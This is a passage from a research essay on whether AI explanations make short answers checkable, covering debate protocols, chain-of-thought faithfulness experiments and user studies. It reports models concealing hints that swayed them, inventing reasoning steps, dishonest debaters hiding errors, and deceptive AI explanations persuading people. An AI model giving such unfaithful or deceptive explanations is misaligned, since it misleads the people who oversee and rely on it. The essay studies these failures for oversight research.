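Leike saw the harder case as a model with a reliable "intuition" that it can't support. Suppose the model writes code that works only if some number N is prime, but can't provide any evidence that N is prime. An AI assistant can point out that the evidence is missing, and the developers then throw out the code, whether the intuition is correct or the model is trying to sneak in a bug. The developers lose some good code and may have to run something slower or do the task themselves. He calls this an alignment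 tax.

In 2022 Leike doubted that the tax would be a major obstacle. He and his colleagues at OpenAI had looked for cases where a model could detect flaws in its own answers but didn't report them when asked, and had struggled to find a clear one. That evidence was limited to the models of the time, and he also noted that the gap between detecting flaws and reporting them wasn't shrinking as models grew.

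### The cost of rejecting unexplained answers

Leike's policy protects an evaluator from bare assertions, since a dishonest model gains nothing by claiming to have an intuition. To guard against obfuscated arguments, the evaluator also has to reject every argument that is too long to check and that a single hidden error would invalidate, including the honest ones.

Barnes and Christiano looked for a feature that would separate honest arguments from dishonest ones and didn't find one. For example, a dishonest debater's argument isn't the reason the debater believes the conclusion. But honest debaters may also have to give arguments that differ from their own reasoning, because they can't expect the judge to share the intuitions they relied on.

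Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right, but can give a checkable explanation for only 40 of the right answers. An evaluator who makes no mistakes approves those 40 and rejects the other 60, of which 50 were right. All the approved answers are right, and if the questions were requests for code, the developers can write the rest themselves. Leike wanted AI systems mainly to help with alignment research, where he thought even a large "alignment tax", such as the loss of these 50 right answers, might be tolerable because the system wouldn't be competing in a market.

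Yes/no decisions often have no such fallback. If a surgeon has to decide tonight whether to operate, rejecting the model's unexplained "yes" means not operating, the same outcome as accepting a "no". So the policy lets one of the two answers take effect without an explanation. The surgeon could demand an explanation for either answer, but if the model has none, the surgeon still has to decide without its help. If the surgeon would get 60 out of 100 such decisions right and the model would get 90, ignoring the model means 40 mistakes instead of 10. Ignoring it may still be the better choice if the model could be placing its 10 mistakes where they do the most harm.

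The policy is safest when one of the answers leads to an action that people can postpone. A regulator can wait for more evidence before approving the hypothetical drug, though patients it would have helped go without it in the meantime.

### Asking for a clearer answer

Leike relied on evaluation being easier than generation for the tasks that matter. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues against the general principle in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. His example is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This is trivial, because a program that prints a word and ends will do. But no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts. Wentworth thinks people get the opposite intuition from problems in NP, where solutions are easy to check by definition.

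One commenter replied that someone who delegates a task doesn't need to be able to judge every possible result. If you ask for a program that halts and get one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and stops when it finds one, you can ask the programmer to try again. Similarly, if you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and can't tell whether it is, you can ask for a taller one. Another commenter suggested requiring a proof that the program halts and sending back any program whose proof is too hard to check, which is Leike's policy applied to programs.

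The reply was that you will only send back programs that look doubtful to you, so an adversary will search for one that looks fine but isn't. Your method of checking therefore has to work on anything the adversary could send. The first commenter answered that another AI system could point out the trick. It may be extremely hard to tell whether code has a security hole, but it is usually easy to confirm a correct report of one. The commenter had looked at some entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out.

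That is a good answer for faults that somebody can find, but it doesn't help with obfuscated arguments, where the honest debater can't point to the false step, even though the judge would recognise it if shown. Another participant objected that even if an AI system reports real problems, people still have no reason to trust it when it reports that there are none.

Asking the programmer to try again also works only because many programs would be acceptable, and some of them obviously halt. A yes/no question is usually about one particular thing, such as whether this program halts or this drug is safe. The right answer is fixed, so an evaluator who can't check it can only ask for a clearer explanation, and there may not be one.

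Sometimes whoever made the thing already has the explanation. Another comment gives the example of a number that is the product of two primes, which is easy to make but hard to recognise. The person who multiplied the primes can provide them as the explanation, but a model that recognised such a number by intuition would have no primes to provide.

Wentworth returned to the disagreement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He thinks most products have flaws that buyers don't notice. For example, a desk and screen may hold the user's neck at an awkward angle and cause pain only much later. He argues that if people's survival depends on even one property of an AI system that they can't easily verify, they can't safely hand over the work of making it safe. A critic responded that Christiano had claimed only that checking is easier than making, not that checking is easy. People who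 miss the flaws in a refrigerator are still better off buying one than building a better one from scratch.

The critic's point is fair for refrigerators, but it doesn't carry over to bare yes/no answers, where judging is no easier than producing.

### Estimating where the error is

In an ordinary debate, Bob loses if he can't find the error in Alice's argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Alice then has to show that his estimates are off. The debate goes as follows:

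1. Alice, the prover, answers yes or no. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the right answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the question into a few subclaims. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
3. If Bob's new figures imply a different probability for the original question, Alice gains points for having called the direction of the discrepancy correctly and loses points for having called it wrongly.
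4. Alice picks the subclaim where she thinks Bob is furthest from the truth, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for that subclaim.
5. Once a subclaim is simple enough, a person judges it. Alice gains or loses points depending on how far Bob's probability was from the person's verdict and whether she called the direction correctly.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten simple subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim 90%, and says that exactly one subclaim is false. His answers are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 3. She picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1 points, but otherwise she loses 0.9, so her average gain is zero even though Bob never found the error. If all ten subclaims were true and Alice knew it, she would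 gain 0.1 points every time.

A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic to attack honest arguments. If a conclusion depends on many subclaims all being true, Bob can cast a little doubt on each, making the conclusion look doubtful without being far wrong about any subclaim Alice can pick. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore needs a stability condition like the one in doubly-efficient debate, but for subclaims. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of flipping between true and false, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of flipping.

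If 8 out of 12 studies find a drug effective, the claim that most studies do so fails once two of the eight are overturned. If those two are picked at random, each of the eight has only a 25% chance of being overturned, yet the claim is certain to fail, so ρ is 4. When an argument needs all ten of its subclaims, one error is enough to make it fail. If that error is equally likely to be in any of them, each has a 10% chance of being wrong, and ρ is 10.

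Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, then whatever Bob does, she can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds. They also proved that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can limit her average payoff to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. This second result doesn't require stability, and Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice. An Alice who is right 80% of the time therefore can't count on more than about 80% of the payoff she could secure by always being right, so training her to maximise her payoff should make her more accurate.

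The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows in proportion to ρ^d. If each claim splits into ten subclaims in each of five rounds, the argument has 100,000 basic claims. If ρ is 4, training needs on the order of 1,000 debates. If every claim is essential, ρ is 10 and training needs on the order of 100,000 debates, so the method has no advantage over checking every basic claim.

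There are other reasons to be cautious about the theorem. It concerns average payoffs, so the result of one debate doesn't establish that a particular answer is right. The proof needs the correct answers to construct Bob, so a good enough Bob exists, but training may not find him. The bound on Bob's work grows at least eightfold with every subclaim added to a round. The first version of the main theorem also contained an error in the definition of stability, which three researchers who joined as co-authors found and fixed for the July 2026 revision.

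Barnes raised a more basic objection in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the forum post in which Brown-Cohen and Irving presented the protocol. She was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it solved the examples from 2020. She argued that an evaluator could already achieve soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was accepting the honest arguments that look the same, and the new protocol rejects those too if they are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Alice can know the right answer and prove every subclaim, but still lose because she has no stable argument.

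How much this matters depends on how often a model that knows an answer can find a stable argument for it. Barnes thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. In his reply, Irving wrote that later experiments had been too underpowered to detect the obfuscated arguments problem. The July 2026 revision still leaves open how to train language models with the protocol.

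Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof, and using prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. The claim that a program has no backdoor may fit neither method. Like a mathematical claim, it can be overturned by a single fault, but people may not be able to define a backdoor precisely enough for a machine to check a proof that there isn't one.

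## Must the explanation show how the model reached its answer?

A model may recall from its training data that 97 is prime and work out the certificate afterwards. The certificate still proves that 97 is prime, even though the model didn't use it to reach its answer.

Many explanations support an answer without proving it. Suppose a model rates a loan applicant as high-risk and points out that the applicant missed three payments last year. A bank employee can confirm the missed payments, but this doesn't prove that the applicant will default. To accept the rating, the employee has to assume that the model weighed those payments sensibly against everything else in the file. If the model based the rating on the applicant's postcode instead, the employee has confirmed a fact that played no part in the rating.

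An explanation is valid if its statements are true and support the answer, and faithful if it reports what led the model to that answer. An explanation can have either property without the other, although *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also requires a faithful explanation to be logically correct.

### Valid but unfaithful, and the reverse

Anthropic traced part of the computation inside its Claude models while they answered simple questions. Three of these four examples come from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

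- Valid and faithful: Claude solved a problem that involved the square root of 0.64 and wrote out its steps. The researchers found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, represented inside the model.
- Valid but unfaithful: Claude added 36 and 59, and when a user asked how, it described carrying the 1. Inside the model, one pathway had estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit.
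- Faithful but invalid: A question comes with a tag that gives the wrong option as the answer. The model picks that option and writes that it did so because of the tag.
- Neither: Claude received a wrong hint about a hard calculation. It worked backwards from the hint and made up steps that led to it.

Anyone can check that carrying the 1 gives 95, however Claude reached the answer. Barez and colleagues give a similar example from medicine. A model might reach a correct diagnosis by copying it from similar cases in its training data, but explain it with textbook knowledge. A doctor could still use the explanation to verify the diagnosis.

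The explanation that mentions the tag gives the evaluator no reason to believe the answer, but it is useful in a different way because it shows that the answer has no other support.

### Hints that models use but don't mention

Most experiments on faithfulness study the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Researchers can't directly observe what caused an answer, so they introduce a known cause.

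In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the right answer always had the same letter. The models often chose that letter for the new questions. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% across a set of tasks, and that the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. When the pattern led the models to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

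Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used more open hints in 2025, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints that all favoured the same wrong option. The five hints given in words changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The share of these runs in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference.

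These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. Young used two methods. In one, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale words, and a panel of three models judged the cases where it found none.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
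| --- | --- | --- |
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question gives this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this option from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A model can mention the professor, give other reasons, and then choose the professor's answer. The word search counts that as acknowledgement, but a judge looking for signs that the model relied on the professor may not. Such differences also make experiments hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, almost twice its score in 2025. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the increase.

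Every hint favoured a wrong option, so all 10,276 answers were wrong, apart from any mistakes in the answer key. Claude Sonnet 4 counted 7,161 answers in which the models acknowledged the hint. An evaluator who approved every answer with a faithful explanation would therefore have approved 7,161 wrong answers.

Young also searched the reasoning traces and final answers for words connected with the hint. These words appeared in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Word searches are a rough measure, but the gap appeared in all 12 models. This gap matters for the remedy Leike and colleagues proposed, because a user who asks for an explanation may see only the one in the final answer.

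### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered a model's reasoning while keeping the question the same. They cut off the chain of thought after each sentence and asked for the model's answer at that point. If the model gives the same answer with no reasoning as with all of it, the reasoning probably didn't produce the answer.

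The reasoning changed the answer of a 175-billion-parameter model more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Without reasoning, the model already got 96% of the easiest science questions right, compared with 28% of the algebra problems.

Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into the model's written reasoning. In one problem, 30% of an imaginary population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The right answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. Its answer depended on the written steps, which is evidence that they were faithful, but the mistake led it to the wrong option.

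Two further tests ruled out some other explanations for why reasoning helps. When dots replaced the reasoning, the model was no more accurate than with no reasoning, so extra computing time alone wasn't enough. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, so the model probably wasn't relying on information hidden in the exact wording.

On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answer less often in the 175-billion-parameter model than in a 13-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues suspected that more capable models rely less on reasoning because they can often predict the answer without it. That makes the measure hard to interpret, since a model can score as less faithful merely because the questions are easier for it. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a later re-test on other models, raises the same objection.

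*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) ran a newer version of the experiment that corrupted individual steps and deleted everything after them. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that in this experiment, steps stopped influencing the answer about 70–85% of the way through the chain. An evaluator who reads only the end of an explanation may therefore be reading the steps that least affected the answer.

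### The same answer to opposite questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful explanations without planting hints. They asked models questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". This experiment is the closest of these to the case Leike and colleagues had in mind, because each answer is one bit and comes with an explanation.

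They built 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions about things like which film came out later or which place is further south. They used automatic raters to remove pairs where both questions could have the same right answer, so in each remaining pair the right answer should be yes to one question and no to the other. Fifteen models from six developers answered each question ten times, reasoning step by step.

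One pair concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the river is south of the salt flat, and it correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. In the example they print, its reasoning was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is in the Southern.

By the same reasoning, the salt flat is south of the river. But when asked whether it is, the model answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. This time its printed explanation was that places on different continents aren't south of each other in any meaningful sense.

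Ordinary mistakes could also produce two matching answers, so Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. For example, it might get one right ten times out of ten and the other no more than five times.
2. On all the questions of that type, the model leaned towards yes or no by at least five percentage points from an even split.
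3. The question on which it did worse was the one whose right answer went against that lean.

The idea is that the lean helped decide the answer, but the explanation left it out. The rates varied widely among the models, all from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Share of pairs counted as unfaithful |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
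| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short thinking budget | 0.04% |

Models that reason at length before answering generally did better, but more reasoning didn't always help. With a budget of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no definite answer at least once on 27.1% of the questions. With 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5%, but the share of unfaithful pairs rose slightly. The researchers found that on some questions the longer responses contained made-up grounds for a yes or no, where the shorter ones had acknowledged that the model lacked the information.

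When the question changed, the explanations changed in two main ways: the model altered the facts, for instance by giving a different release date for the same film, or it kept the facts and switched the argument, as with the salt flat. Among the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, the median share of those pairs with altered facts alone was 52%, and the median share with a switched argument and no altered facts was 18%.

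The altered facts might have an innocent cause, since rewording a question could lead a model to recall a different date and base its answer on it. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't settled whether the altered facts or the answer came first. But different recall can't explain the cases where the facts stayed the same. They could also partly predict the lean from the model's internal state before it had written any reasoning.

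The lowest rates deserve less weight than the highest, because ambiguous questions could explain a handful of unfaithful pairs but hardly a rate of 13%. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous, even after repeated filtering that lowered the range of rates from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%. When they collected many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met the conditions.

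An evaluator can catch many of these wrong answers without knowing about the model's bias. Looking up the film's release date will show that the explanation is false. An evaluator who can't look it up can swap the two films in the question and ask again. If the model answers yes both times, at least one answer is wrong. This check requires no knowledge of films or geography, but it won't catch the error if the model consistently gets the order of the two dates wrong.

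Arcuschin and colleagues also found right answers with bad explanations. They gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n has a solution in positive whole numbers a, b and c. Only n = 1 works, for example with a = 3, b = 2 and c = 3.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave that answer. For larger n, it tried one combination with n = 2, found that it failed, and claimed that a careful examination had ruled out all the others. Its reasoning contained no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step invalid. An evaluator who insists on a valid explanation would be correct to reject this answer, even though it is right, because the same explanation could have accompanied a wrong one.

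They conclude that written reasoning is often more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for confirming correct ones. A false date gives an evaluator good reason to reject the explanation, but an evaluator who finds no fault still can't be sure that the model has left nothing out.

### Do these tests overstate the problem?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A model's computation involves many processes running in parallel, so any short account has to omit some of them. Leaving out the hint doesn't make the rest of the account false.

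They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, whose explanations failed to mention the hint at least 80% of the time. When they then replaced those explanations entirely with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. In those cases the explanation had contributed to the answer.

They also asked for several explanations of the same answer. With 16 attempts, Google's Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, while the two Llama models from Meta stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was a tag or a visual mark.

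In another test, the researchers gave the model the original question without the hint, along with the reasoning it had written when it saw the hint. This made the model more likely to give the hinted answer. The reasoning had therefore passed on some of the hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

One weakness is that the model they used to detect mentions of the hint was inaccurate. Only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, and it detected only 31% of the real ones. The main comparisons still gave the same results when they kept only explanations that contained none of the hint's words.

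Zaman and Srivastava make a good case that these explanations played a part in producing the answers. But that helps an evaluator only a little, because evaluators usually read one explanation, not 16. If the professor influenced the reasoning but the explanation doesn't say so, the evaluator sees what looks like an independent argument for an answer that the model partly took from the professor.

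In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the blogger nostalgebraist defends written reasoning on different grounds. According to Arcuschin and colleagues, nostalgebraist argues that other ways of explaining a model's behaviour have similar problems with faithfulness and convey less. That is a reason to keep reading the reasoning, but not to accept an answer because of it.

### When the model can't do without the reasoning

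METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued that the usual hints are too easy. A model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect the hint to show up in its reasoning. If the model needs to write out steps to work something out, those steps should appear in the reasoning.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) used mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve on their own and added clues of varying difficulty. One clue gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer was 4,056. A model that got the problem right had almost certainly used the clue.

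METR examined 21,272 runs in which the models needed written reasoning to use the clue. A model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue in only three of them. This standard was relaxed, since a model could pass by working through the clue even if it attributed the clue to a dream. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, they weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues.

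Another model, OpenAI's o3, then read the reasoning without seeing the clue and judged whether the first model had used one. It detected 99.3% of the cases where the first model had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those where it hadn't. If 100 out of 10,000 answers relied on a clue, o3 would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others. That would be accurate enough to decide which answers to examine more closely, but not to reject every flagged answer.

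METR had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to rely on the clues. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time. METR also replaced multiple-choice questions with questions that had whole-number answers, so that the models couldn't succeed by guessing.

That change limits what the result can show about low-bandwidth answers. A model may need to reason to answer hard yes/no questions reliably, but it has a 50% chance of guessing any one of them correctly, so a right answer isn't evidence that it needed the reasoning. The model may also have chosen its answer before it began reasoning. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, reports evidence that models from three families do this on multiple-choice questions. The researchers found that the models internally represented a belief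 about each option while processing the question.

Other recent work supports part of METR's argument. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark on which monitors did worse when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when extra information shaped the intermediate reasoning. It also cites evidence that how much a reasoning trace helps a reader predict whether an answer is right depends on the reader's ability, which suggests that traces help weak verifiers less.

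Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, monitoring that reasoning can fail, as the title of *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) indicates. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) points out that a model can faithfully report distorted reasoning and still mislead the reader.

### Which short answers need a faithful explanation?

An explanation doesn't have to show how the model reached its answer if the evaluator can check everything the answer depends on, such as a number's factors or the input that unlocks a backdoor. Two release dates are also enough to show which film came out first, if the evaluator looks them up. It doesn't matter whether the model found this support before or after choosing its answer.

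Forecasts are different because the facts in the explanation don't determine the answer. Suppose two models predict that a company will miss a debt payment this year, and both cite the same true figures for falling sales. The first bases its answer on the evidence, and predicts a missed payment for 80% of the companies that go on to miss one and 20% of those that don't. The second tends to answer "yes" and look for supporting figures afterwards, so it predicts a missed payment for 95% of the companies that miss one and 90% of those that don't.

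If half of all such companies miss a payment, Bayes' theorem gives an 80% chance that the first model's "yes" is right, but only about 51% for the second's. The two models may give identical explanations, although a faithful one from the second would have mentioned its lean toward "yes". An evaluator with a long record of each model's forecasts could discover the difference without reading explanations, but no such record exists for new kinds of question.

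The explanation of a risk rating can also omit the factor that decided it, and that factor may be one the evaluator would have forbidden. The bank employee can check every missed payment the explanation lists without learning that the postcode decided the rating. The employee would learn more by asking for a second rating with the postcode removed than by asking for a longer explanation. This reverses the hint test, and it works only for factors that somebody thinks to remove.

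When evaluators ask about the model's own motives, they are asking for a faithful report. For example, "Did the professor's opinion affect your answer?" is a yes/no question that no fact about the original question's subject can settle. Similarly, when Claude says it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, its explanation shows that the sum is 95 but misdescribes how Claude computed it.

An evaluator can check what a model did more easily than why it did it. If a model reports that it tried 10,000 inputs on a program and none unlocked it, the evaluator needs to know that the tests took place. The evaluator can confirm this from a log kept by the computer that ran them, without any insight into the model's reasoning.

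## Do people catch more wrong answers when given an explanation?

An explanation that points to something checkable helps only if the reader checks it. Experiments can show whether people do. In the simplest kind, two groups see a question and an AI system's answer, and one group also sees a single explanation. Both groups then accept or reject the answer. If explanations make short answers checkable, the group that sees them should accept fewer wrong answers than the other group, and about as many right ones. Researchers call accepting an AI system's wrong answers over-reliance.

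### How better accuracy can hide worse checking

Many studies report only how often people reach the right answer with the system's help. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a problem with this measure. In every earlier study they tabulated, explanations had raised people's accuracy, but the AI system alone would have been more accurate still. In one study, participants trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with help from a system that was right 87.0% of the time.

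When a system is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often can raise their accuracy, even if they notice fewer of its mistakes. Suppose a system answers about 87% of yes-or-no questions correctly. People accept 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and give the opposite answer whenever they reject one. They will be right about 69% of the time. If explanations raise these acceptance rates to 90% and 80%, people will be right about 81% of the time, but they will accept twice as many wrong answers.

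Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing questions on which the system was about as accurate as unaided people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and others answered multiple-choice logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The system was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. One group saw the system's answer and confidence, and other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was highlighted words or phrases. For the LSAT questions, a researcher prepared a one- or two-sentence justification for every option, right or wrong, in the same style.

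On the beer reviews, participants were right 89% of the time with the confidence figure alone and 88% of the time when they also saw the system's explanation. The difference wasn't significant on any of the three tasks. But on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explanations made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the overall averages don't show.

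The exception was book reviews, where explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the system was wrong. Most people working alone had judged those same reviews correctly, and the researchers suggest that participants who saw the system make obvious mistakes learned to rely on it less. This is only partly encouraging, because evaluators who can spot a mistake on their own have little need for an explanation.

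Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which should have helped them work out when to distrust the system. Someone who asks for an explanation because there is no answer key doesn't get this feedback.

Asking people whether an explanation helped is a poor substitute for measuring what they accept. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw expert-chosen highlights rated the system useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence figure, but the highlights did not significantly improve accuracy. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (how coherent and understandable it appears) from its utility (whether it helps someone achieve a goal, such as making more accurate decisions).

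### Fact-checking with ChatGPT

Highlighted words explain little, but language models can now write a paragraph in support of any answer. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested such paragraphs on 80 crowd workers. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles, aiming to fool fact-checkers. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

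The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw ten paragraphs that a search tool had found on Wikipedia. The third saw a verdict and a short explanation that ChatGPT had written from those paragraphs, and the fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. (The fifth saw arguments for both verdicts, as in a debate.)

On average, participants were right 74% of the time with an explanation, 73% with the paragraphs and 59% with neither. Reading an explanation took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half minutes for the paragraphs. The results differed depending on whether ChatGPT's verdict was right.

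| What participants saw | Agreed with ChatGPT when it was right | Agreed with ChatGPT when it was wrong | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 1.20 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 46% | 1.72 |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 65% | 1.34 |
| Both | 87% | 57% | 1.53 |

When ChatGPT was wrong, participants who read its explanation were right less often than if they had tossed a coin. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, which suggests that the wrong explanations didn't make them look harder. Given that ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly, Bayes' theorem implies that 83% of the verdicts the explanation group agreed with would be right, compared with 86% for the group that read the paragraphs.

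The study can't show how much of the harm came from the explanation. The first two groups never saw ChatGPT's verdict, so "agreed" means only that they reached the same conclusion. If ChatGPT had said "false" without an explanation, it might have misled people just as much. Each group also had only 16 members, and only about a fifth of the explanations were wrong, so the figures for wrong verdicts are rough.

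In 100 minutes, an evaluator can judge about 99 claims with explanations but only 40 with paragraphs. The time saved doesn't make up for the errors, because people make these errors on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong. More judgements of the same kind would mostly reinforce its mistakes.

Si and colleagues also asked participants how they had reached their decisions. In the group that saw only explanations, 40.7% of the accounts of overruling a wrong explanation mentioned that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, but then wrote that Hughes died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A participant noticed that the explanation agreed with the claim. If ChatGPT had argued consistently for its wrong verdict, this participant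 would have had no contradiction to notice.

When people rejected a correct explanation, they most often relied on their own knowledge or a guess. One participant wrongly recalled from a tour of Alcatraz that the prison had a music room for well-behaved inmates.

### Length, detail and confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much people trust an answer after reading the model's explanation. The 301 participants estimated the probability that an answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models were right 50–63% of the time.

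People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, the researchers fixed the model's answer before asking for an explanation, so a longer explanation didn't mean a better answer.

These explanations left out some information the models had about their own reliability. On multiple-choice questions, a model assigns a probability to each option, and these probabilities indicated which answers were right more accurately than people's estimates did. When the researchers matched the opening words of the explanation to the model's probability, so that the wording expressed uncertainty when the probability was low, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

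This is useful for someone consulting a cooperative model, but it doesn't make the answer easier to check. The reader is accepting the model's estimate of its own accuracy, so the method would fail with a model that sounded certain of everything.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, compared verdicts given alone with verdicts given with a reason, the comparison most relevant to the remedy Leike and colleagues proposed. They asked 1,192 people to rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements on a scale from definitely false to definitely true. After each rating, participants saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their answer. Some saw only "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. About half the feedback was deceptive.

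Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than wrong verdicts without explanations did. They were also more persuasive than honest explanations. Participants who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not necessarily less likely to be misled.

One example suggests a possible reason the honest explanations were weaker. Someone denying a false story often has nothing to describe, whereas a supporter can invent details. A false headline said that Planned Parenthood, the American reproductive health organisation, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation was that the organisation hadn't mentioned such an event. The deceptive one described a nationwide bus tour, including the campaign's name and a stop in Raleigh.

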